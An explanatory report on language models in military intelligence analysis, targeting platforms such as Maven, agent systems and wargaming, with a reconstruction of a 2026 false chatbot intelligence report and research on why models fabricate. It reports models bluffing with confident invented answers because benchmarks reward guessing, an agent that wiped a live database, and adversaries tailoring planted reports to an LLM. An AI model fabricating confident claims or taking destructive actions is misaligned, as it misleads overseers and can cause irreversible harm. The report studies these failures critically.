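# Generative AI in Intelligence Analysis, Targeting and Wargaming: Reliability and the Work of Verification

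## What are language models asked to do in intelligence, targeting and wargaming?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Armed forces and intelligence agencies began using LLMs in the early 2020s. Intelligence analysts use them to sort, translate and summarise reports and to draft assessments. Targeting staffs, who work out what a force will attack and with which weapons, use software that now includes LLMs. Designers of wargames (structured simulations of conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences) have tried using them to write scenarios, play and umpire. The model is usually part of a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes.

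### How the models work

An LLM operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

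where the bar means "given". Developers set the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting the numbers so that the token which actually followed becomes more probable. Further training on sample answers and on people's ratings makes the model follow instructions. Nothing in this procedure compares a sentence with the world. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which grew out of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, held with an Australian partner, lists this among the reasons why models produce plausible statements with no basis in fact.

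A model trained on public text contains nothing about last night's intercepts, so retrieval is used to supply them. When an analyst types a question, a search engine finds the best-matching passages in a store of documents and places them before the question. The model then uses both to generate its answer. SCSP credits the method with better answers and fewer wrong inferences. But if the search misses a document, the model answers without it, and the reader has no way of noticing.

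An agent is an LLM that calls tools over several steps. The model generates a request in a fixed format, such as a database query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another query, until it generates a final answer or reaches a limit. An agent can therefore gather its own material, but it can also base later steps on an earlier mistake.

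Detection models, which are older and narrower than LLMs, take an image and output boxes, each with a label and a score. Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound at the edge of a town. The detection model marks fourteen vehicles and labels two of them missile transporters, with a score of 0.91. An analyst gives an LLM those labels, six reports from human sources and two intercepted calls, and asks what the compound is for. The LLM answers that the site probably resupplies a missile unit.

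Both outputs may be wrong, for unrelated reasons. If the detection model was trained mostly on images of European winters, it may mistake a water tanker for a missile transporter in sand and hard shadow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) call this kind of mismatch a classic example in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The LLM may attribute a report about another compound to this one, or drop a "reportedly". Anyone with the photograph can recheck the tanker, but finding the misattributed report requires the original reports, because nothing in the LLM's paragraph reveals the mistake. One error can also lead to another, as when the LLM receives a doubtful label with a score and states flatly that the site holds missile transporters. Many current LLMs also accept images, so one model can do both jobs and make both kinds of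 error.

### Intelligence: from collection to finished report

In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret things for them because they cannot go and look for themselves. A military planner, for example, cannot inspect an enemy's missile systems in person. The customer of a report is therefore badly placed to check it, whether or not an LLM was involved.

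*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which two British intelligence bodies commissioned, describes four functions of British intelligence that run side by side. Officials set requirements (tasking), agencies gather information (collection), analysts weigh everything available on the question (all-source assessment), and the finished product goes to decision-makers (dissemination). Hughes and colleagues expect AI-derived material to enter at collection or assessment, and they leave analysts responsible for explaining its limits.

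At the tasking stage, an LLM could turn a minister's loose question into a list of specific things to find out. At the collection stage, it can translate and filter material. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, mentions sifting intercepted communications in several languages, but adds that sparse and scattered data in classified environments remain an obstacle.

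LLMs have the most potential uses in assessment, and SCSP describes them in some detail. Analysts begin the day with triage, picking out new reports that support, contradict or complicate what they already think. An LLM could rank the reports and flag a sudden spike on one subject. Practitioners in SCSP's workshops reasonably objected that a filter passing only the most relevant items would take away the half-relevant reading that builds analysts' expertise. When an analyst plans a paper, an LLM could list ten possible causes of unrest in a country, or help test several hypotheses against the same evidence. It could then draft all or part of the paper. Before release, colleagues in other offices and a chain of editors review the text, and an LLM could check its sourcing, classification markings and logic. For dissemination, it could cut the assessment to different lengths for different readers.

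It is harder to establish how much of this agencies actually do. SCSP found in 2024 that managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim, since a person may choose the question and the sources, and approve the result, even when a machine drafts the whole report. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would enter all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and that humans would keep the important decisions. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists their intended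 tasks as drafting assessments, spotting trends and verifying findings. If the same model drafts a finding and verifies it, it may repeat its own error when checking.

### Targeting: from nomination to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, divides the work into six phases, which may overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and combat assessment. Most opportunities for an LLM to affect the choice of target arise during target development.

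That phase starts when somebody nominates an entity, such as a radar site or a fuel depot. Targeting staff then open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. An LLM could search incoming reports for candidates, fill in the folder and draft the passage on what the entity does for the adversary. That passage is important because the doctrine defines a target by its function for the adversary, so the case for targeting a warehouse depends on the description of what happens inside it.

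The next step, vetting, is optional. The commander can ask intelligence agencies to examine a candidate that is at high risk of being mischaracterised or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every candidate because this would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. An LLM could compare the folder with the underlying reports and list any conflicts. It could also influence which candidates go to vetting, since a folder that reads smoothly gives less cause for doubt.

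A board or similar body must confirm that each candidate target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, while a military lawyer advises the commander and staff. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list. An LLM could identify gaps in a target folder or draft a legal summary for the lawyer to correct. Checking a location against the no-strike list requires exact matching, so an ordinary database suits that task better. Staffs do need help with this check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners at several headquarters who keep their lists in spreadsheets and slides, so someone with an old copy may plan a strike on a place that has since moved to the no-strike list.

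Subordinate commands submit validated targets for a given period (this step, too, is called nomination), staff merge them into one ranked list, and the commander approves it. Planners also match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using a numerical process alone to decide on a strike. RUSI reports that military platforms now offer AI tools for tasks including damage estimates, courses of action and matching weapons to targets. It doesn't specify what kind of model is used for each task, and many of the tools need not be LLMs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can reliably choose the weapons. They recommend assigning aircraft with the kind of routing algorithm that parcel companies use, and think generative AI could help draft the instructions for aircrews.

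After the strike, analysts judge what it achieved. For this step, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco specifically name LLMs and agents as a way to get through pilots' mission reports and damage assessments faster.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is planned ahead of time. The standard American cycle for air strikes takes 72 hours. Targets that turn up during the day's operations go through a faster process called dynamic targeting. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about such a target before the attack. A fast drafting tool is most appealing in dynamic targeting, where staff also have the least time to check its drafts.

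### Wargaming: from scenario to adjudication

A wargame starts with a scenario that sets out who is in dispute, what forces each side has, what each side knows, and what event starts the crisis. An LLM can write one in minutes and then vary it. SCSP says a model used to generate scenarios needs to be plausible more than explainable, because the analyst wants possibilities to think about. According to RUSI, American forces already use AI tools to produce variations of training scenarios very quickly, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy makes exercises that don't use AI subject to review by cost officials.

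Players then make moves, such as ordering a blockade or quietly asking a neighbour to close its airspace. An LLM can advise a team, play a minor country when no expert is available, or play every side at once, which lets the organisers run the game hundreds of times.

Adjudication decides the outcome of each move in a wargame. Some games use rules, tables and dice or a computer model of combat, while others rely on an experienced umpire's judgement. Prussian officers played both rule-based and umpire-judged games in the nineteenth century. Rules are consistent but don't cover moves such as a private diplomatic approach to a neighbouring country. An umpire can judge any move, but slowly and with personal prejudices. An LLM looks attractive as an umpire because it accepts any move in plain language and returns a consequence at once. However, that consequence may not be realistic, and there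 is usually no real event to check it against. A mistake in adjudication can do harm after the game if a commander applies the lesson to a war plan.

### The verification burden

Each of these tasks requires producing an output and checking whether it is sound enough to act on. The verification burden is the time, skill and independent information that this checking takes.

Suppose an LLM condenses forty reports into one page in seconds. Checking the page against the reports, at five minutes each, takes an analyst three hours and twenty minutes. If every sentence carries a reference, the analyst can read only the cited passages, which is much quicker and will catch a misquotation, but will not reveal that the summary left out a report contradicting the rest. Finding an omission requires reading everything. The analyst may also need skills that the summary did not seem to call for, such as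 knowledge of the reports' original language. Even a full check confirms only that the page agrees with the reports. If thirty of the forty repeat one informant, the page may summarize them accurately and still be false, and the analyst would need information from outside the reports to show that.

The amount of checking required varies greatly by task. A list of scenarios for discussion needs hardly any. A validation program checks an order in a rigid format. A sentence about what happens inside a warehouse may need a new satellite pass or a human source. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI support with tasks such as transcription and research could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, but a tool saves time on a given task only if checking its output takes less time than the tool frees. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that a system with all the data in one place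 should make double-checking easier, but fear that officers will do less of it because they assume the system has already done it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The AI Now Institute's *generative ai is learning to spy for the us military* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits, who sees little reason to expect that human reviewers can catch every mistake.

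### Why these errors differ from office errors

An LLM may get the total wrong when it summarises invoices for an accountant, but intelligence sources, unlike most invoices, also deceive on purpose. Informants invent things for money, governments plant documents, and armies camouflage vehicles and control their radio emissions. A summary that gives equal weight to every report favours whoever planted the most reports. An adversary who suspects that an LLM reads incoming reports first may also start tailoring planted reports to the LLM.

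The accountant will also learn that the total was wrong, probably by the end of the quarter. An assessment of a foreign leader's intentions may stay unsettled for years, until an archive opens or a defector talks, and some are never settled. SCSP suggests that agencies could judge an AI system by its past performance, as they do a human source. That is sensible where outcomes become known, but agencies can't compile a record of performance without them.

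Unlike an error in a company's accounts, a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and note that such mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Both attacks happened before current LLMs existed. Damage assessment can establish that a building has collapsed, but checking whether it was the right building requires the intelligence used to select it. If an LLM drafted that part of the target folder, someone has to go back to the original reports.

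## How are language models built into military targeting and intelligence systems today?

The Maven Smart System, the American military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, puts many of these tasks on one screen. The data company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use computer vision to help analysts review drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. About 50,000 people used the platform in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

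### Maven layer by layer

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public description of the platform. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Much of this material is Palantir's description of its own product, so it is good evidence of which parts exist but weak evidence of how well they work.

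The lowest layer of these systems is data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to Maven in 2024, by Manson's count, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Some of the combined data may be old. A ten-year-old database entry can appear on the same map as this morning's drone video, so an analyst needs the date of each to know which to trust.

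Detection models search the imagery. When one finds an object such as a vehicle or launcher, Maven draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen, and the user can confirm or correct the label. The map interface then shows these detections together with other intelligence, the positions of friendly forces, and information about civilians in the area.

Another layer matches targets to weapons. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same feeds. None of these steps requires an LLM. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The Decoder's *US military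 uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the software also considers stockpiles and a weapon's past performance, and uses "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That phrase could describe a fixed set of rules or an LLM drafting a legal argument, and the two would need very different checks.

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects LLMs from other companies to the data in Maven. CSIS lists three tools that use it. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build, test and release functions that call an LLM. An officer might build one that reads each pilot's report and records whether the target was destroyed. If the instruction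 fails to distinguish "destroyed" from "probably destroyed", the function will repeat that mistake in every report it processes.

Maven also has an LLM-powered library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. According to Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, LLMs can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent receives detections from drone sensors and recommends possible next steps. An LLM that receives only the labels, and not the images, cannot detect that a water tanker has been mislabeled as a missile transporter.

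### One target on its way through Maven

Suppose the walled compound from the previous section, with its two doubtful missile transporters, goes through Maven. The table separates what the software does from what people do and gives the basis for each step.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A detection model boxes two vehicles and labels them missile transporters. | An analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the labels. | CSIS describes this feature. |
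| Research | An LLM assistant searches the reports on the compound and drafts a summary. | The analyst writes the question and decides whether to open the original reports. | Inference from Palantir's description of its assistants |
| Nomination | Maven adds the compound to a list of possible targets. | An officer proposes it for attack. | American doctrine, and Palantir's mention of "target management" |
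| Review | An LLM may help fill in the target folder or rank the compound against other targets. | Staff check the no-strike list, a lawyer advises, and the commander approves the target. | Doctrine for the human part; disputed press reports for the LLM's part |
| Matching | An algorithm ranks the units that could strike. | An officer chooses one. | Pentagon demonstrations |
| Strike | Maven carries the order and shows the feeds. | An officer with the authority to do so orders the strike. | Pentagon demonstrations; doctrine for the authority |
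| Assessment | An LLM may summarise the damage reports. | An analyst judges what the strike achieved. | Inference |

A person acts at every step, and Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. But accepting a label takes a click, while checking the summary against the reports may take hours. CSIS's description of the demonstrations goes directly from selecting a detected target to comparing aircraft and doesn't mention this check. The makers of a short video may have left it out, but it is where somebody ought to ask what the evidence for the transporters is. The older arrangement was slow partly because people had to carry detections from one system to the next, and each of them had a chance to notice a mistake.

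### The claimed gains in speed

The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Harper reports that Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

CSIS calls the first day's total of 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain the baseline. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without Maven. The number of strikes alone therefore cannot demonstrate a tenfold effect, though the claim could still hold for the number of targets that a staff of a given size can handle. Planning had also started before the war, so staff did not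 have to find all 1,000 targets that day. The average over the full 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which depends on the supply of aircraft and munitions as well as on the software.

The best-known measure of staff effort comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the comparison at the start of their study. The figures compare an exercise with a real war, in which the enemy hides and a wrong target kills people. They are also weak evidence about today's LLMs, because Palantir and the AI company Anthropic only announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. CSIS says no leading AI company had done so earlier.

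Only one of the three figures concerns LLMs, and it is the weakest. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without any measurement to support it. It is unclear whether the official meant the time from detection to strike, the number of targets per analyst, or something else.

All of these claims concern speed or volume, and none includes a count of how many targets were correctly identified in the target folder. Defense officials also told reporters that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to Terrill. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people eight hours. Some of the processing may be only indexing, but where an LLM summarises the pages, people can check only a small fraction of the summaries against the originals.

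### What Claude did in Iran and Venezuela

When the campaign began, Claude was the LLM inside Maven and the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Accounts differ on what Claude did.

The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance as planners prepared for a possible attack. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes this passage, which the Post attributed to two people. The article's opening, reprinted by The News as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cites three people familiar with the system for Maven's part in real-time targeting. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification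 and simulating battle scenarios, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes, without giving a source, a combined system that lists radar stations or missile batteries, ranks them and draws up new lists after each attack.

The New York Times (2026), in an article about the strike on a school in Minab, wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The article relies on unnamed officials and people briefed on the investigation, but gives no source for this statement. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites a source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities, who said that Claude's main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports and that humans still drove targeting.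 Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules work together and gives no direct targeting recommendations. The longer analysis behind the Defense One article, Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, calls its own picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative".

These accounts may be compatible. The Post's sentence is about Maven, which contains much besides Claude. For example, an officer might ask for the most important air-defence sites near a port. Claude would turn the question into a database query, and ordinary software would return sixty entries, with coordinates, that analysts and detection models had added earlier. Claude would then rank the entries and write a one-line justification for each. It would be accurate to say that Claude suggested and ranked sixty targets, and also that it created none of them.

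Even on the narrower account, Claude could affect what American forces attacked. An officer with time to study ten sites will probably start at the top of the list, and an analyst who receives a summary may never open a report that it leaves out. If Claude generated coordinates itself instead of copying them from a database, they could be wrong even if every source was correct. Finding out which it did would require the system's logs. CBS News noted in March that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was deploying its AI tools. There is fairly good evidence that Claude helped officers find and organise intelligence for the campaign, but the claim that it ranked targets rests mainly on two unnamed people.

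Less is known about the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the raid. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, dates the raid to January 2026, while CSIS dates it to February. CSIS also says the military used Claude through a Palantir system, which it does not specify. None of these sources describes a task that Claude performed.

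### Which models run on classified networks now

Claude has since lost its place in Maven. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products. On 20 March, a Marine colonel told Janes that his service would not use Claude within Maven. An appeals court upheld one of the government's two orders against Anthropic on 25 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic was still contesting that ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

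In May the Pentagon announced agreements to bring seven other companies onto its secret and top-secret networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report, says newer entrants reported that the approval process had shrunk from 18 months or more to under three months. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists Oracle as an eighth company. An agreement does not mean that a model is in use. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply computing infrastructure, and Reflection had not yet released any model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the deals and told DefenseScoop (2026) that she expected them to help with paperwork such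 as briefing notes and rigid forms.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. All the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", he said. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. His remarks, reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), are the main basis for saying that ChatGPT and Grok now run in Maven. Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his claim about users' preferences deserves some caution. Google also has a deal for classified work, but that does not show that its Gemini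 model is available in Maven.

The change of models makes the record from Iran harder to use. Palantir says its software works with any model, so one can replace another while the interface stays the same. The new model may leave different facts out of a summary or interpret the same instruction differently. What officers learned about Claude's mistakes during the campaign may not hold for ChatGPT or Grok, and a function built and tested in Maven Logic with one model needs testing again with the next.

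### Agents that look for targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. According to the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir supplies the foundation, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies software that coordinates the agents. The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The department says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and promises rigorous testing, but the release contains no test results.

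With Maven's assistants, a person begins by asking a question. Agents that scan continuously select what to report and when, so a person may first act only after that selection has been made. A commander who can reject any option on the screen still cannot consider a development that the agents left out.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about whether such agents are ready. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues from the mathematics of computation that an LLM performs a limited number of operations for each token, so it will fail at a task that requires more operations than its tokens provide, but will still produce an answer. This warning is sound for a model asked to work everything out in text. It applies less to an agent that passes the heavy calculation to ordinary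 software, although the agent must still choose the right calculation and interpret the result. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and a publication about agents, says he has seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he also mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database.

Many defence offices are now deploying AI agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge, and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

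### The GenAI.mil portal

Most defence personnel are more likely to encounter an LLM on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon introduced in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Before the dispute, the department had also planned to add Claude. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal.

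The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil had no connection to the official's inbox and no way to build agents. Others may be able to build agents, since a Navy photograph in the same article shows the portal's task force teaching sailors to do so in July. Another official refuses to see any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. The official wants staff to learn the skill, but the rule does not require them to check the output, and they may take the same habit to classified work.

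### Intelligence agencies and other countries

The intelligence agencies have disclosed less about their own LLMs. The main evidence for the CIA is still its deputy director's April 2026 announcement. CSIS says some parts of the intelligence community use Maven. From 2022 the NGA produced Maven's detection models and handled imagery, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that office to take over the whole platform. Batir's description of what LLMs do and the fivefold estimate both come from people who worked at the NGA, so neither is independent.

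Israel also uses Maven, according to five people who spoke to the Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and were familiar with the matter. The report links Claude only to the American version and does not say whether the Israeli one contains an LLM. NATO bought Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and declared it fully operational in June 2026. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish article based on Reuters reporting, describes how the system processes satellite and radar data but does not mention an LLM. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because a private company's staff might gain access to a national military database.

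The evidence that Britain, Ukraine and China use LLMs in targeting is thin, and no public account is as detailed as the one for Maven. The British study by Hughes and colleagues covers how assessors should handle AI-derived material, but it doesn't show that a particular model is in service. Chinese military research papers and tenders don't establish this either, since an army can study or order a model long before its targeting staff use one.

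## Why do language models put false statements into intelligence reports?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, but a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, and other outlets retell it with small differences.

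### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The error began with a ship's manifest, a list of its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had produced about the manifest. Nobody has published the analyst's question, and its wording matters because "what is this ship carrying?" and "could any of this cargo serve a nuclear programme?" can lead to different answers.

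According to Ynetnews, the chatbot then combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. But according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot this material. If the chatbot searched the classified databases itself, it almost certainly ran on a government network, and the analyst may never have seen the passages it based its answer on. If the analyst pasted the material in, the chatbot could have been an ordinary commercial product, and the analyst had at least handled the evidence.

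CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government tool. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, knowing which kind was used would reveal little about the model's quality, but it would help show which documents the model could access.

The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. This step may have done as much harm as the first. Readers know to be wary of a chatbot's answer, but the finished report looked like any other, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out, and commanders treated it as accurate. The chatbot's first answer may also have contained a hedge that the reformatting removed, though only the saved text could show that.

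The report circulated across the military, and preparations began. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found that the analyst had used a chatbot, and called the operation off. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. It is unclear what prompted them to look. A routine review this late would be a weak safeguard, and a check made only out of curiosity would mean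 that there was no safeguard.

Perfil notes that the ship's name, the exact date and the AI model are not public. CNN did not specify the real cargo or the ship's destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is not known which checks the report passed before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew of the error. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The sources may have known that the report was false, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted, and as Perfil notes, the public evidence cannot settle it.

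Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the material they released does not independently establish the failure. In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on topics including the retention of AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The analyst's prompts and the chatbot's answers would resolve most of the open questions, if the military kept them.

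### Why a model guesses

Engineers usually call this kind of error a hallucination. A plainer word is fabrication, meaning a statement that the model presents as true but that neither its sources nor the facts support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

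They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Their proof compares generating statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can do the easier task after a fashion: one counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. If that sorting often goes wrong, so must the model's own statements:

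err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements sorted wrongly in a test that is half valid statements and half random false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, and is usually small after pretraining.

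For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If the sorting fails on 20 percent of the test and δ is close to zero, then at least 2 × 0.20 − 1/364, or about 40 percent, of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

Sorting works well only where the text follows a pattern, as spelling does. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can only memorise it, and a single mention gives it little to go on. Kalai and colleagues re-derive an earlier result: after pretraining, the rate of fabrication should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. Intelligence work involves many facts that no general rule reveals, such as what one ship carries on one voyage or who commands a depot this month, and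 most of them never appear in public text.

Developers use the second stage, post-training, partly to reduce fabrication. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual scoring of models undermines that effort. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is better than the zero for admitting ignorance even when p is one in a hundred. A model that admits uncertainty and never fabricates will score below an otherwise similar model that always guesses, so developers who tune their models for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". In an intelligence report, an exact date looks like a sign of good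 sourcing.

If a benchmark deducted c points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, because they doubt that a few special tests for fabrication can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

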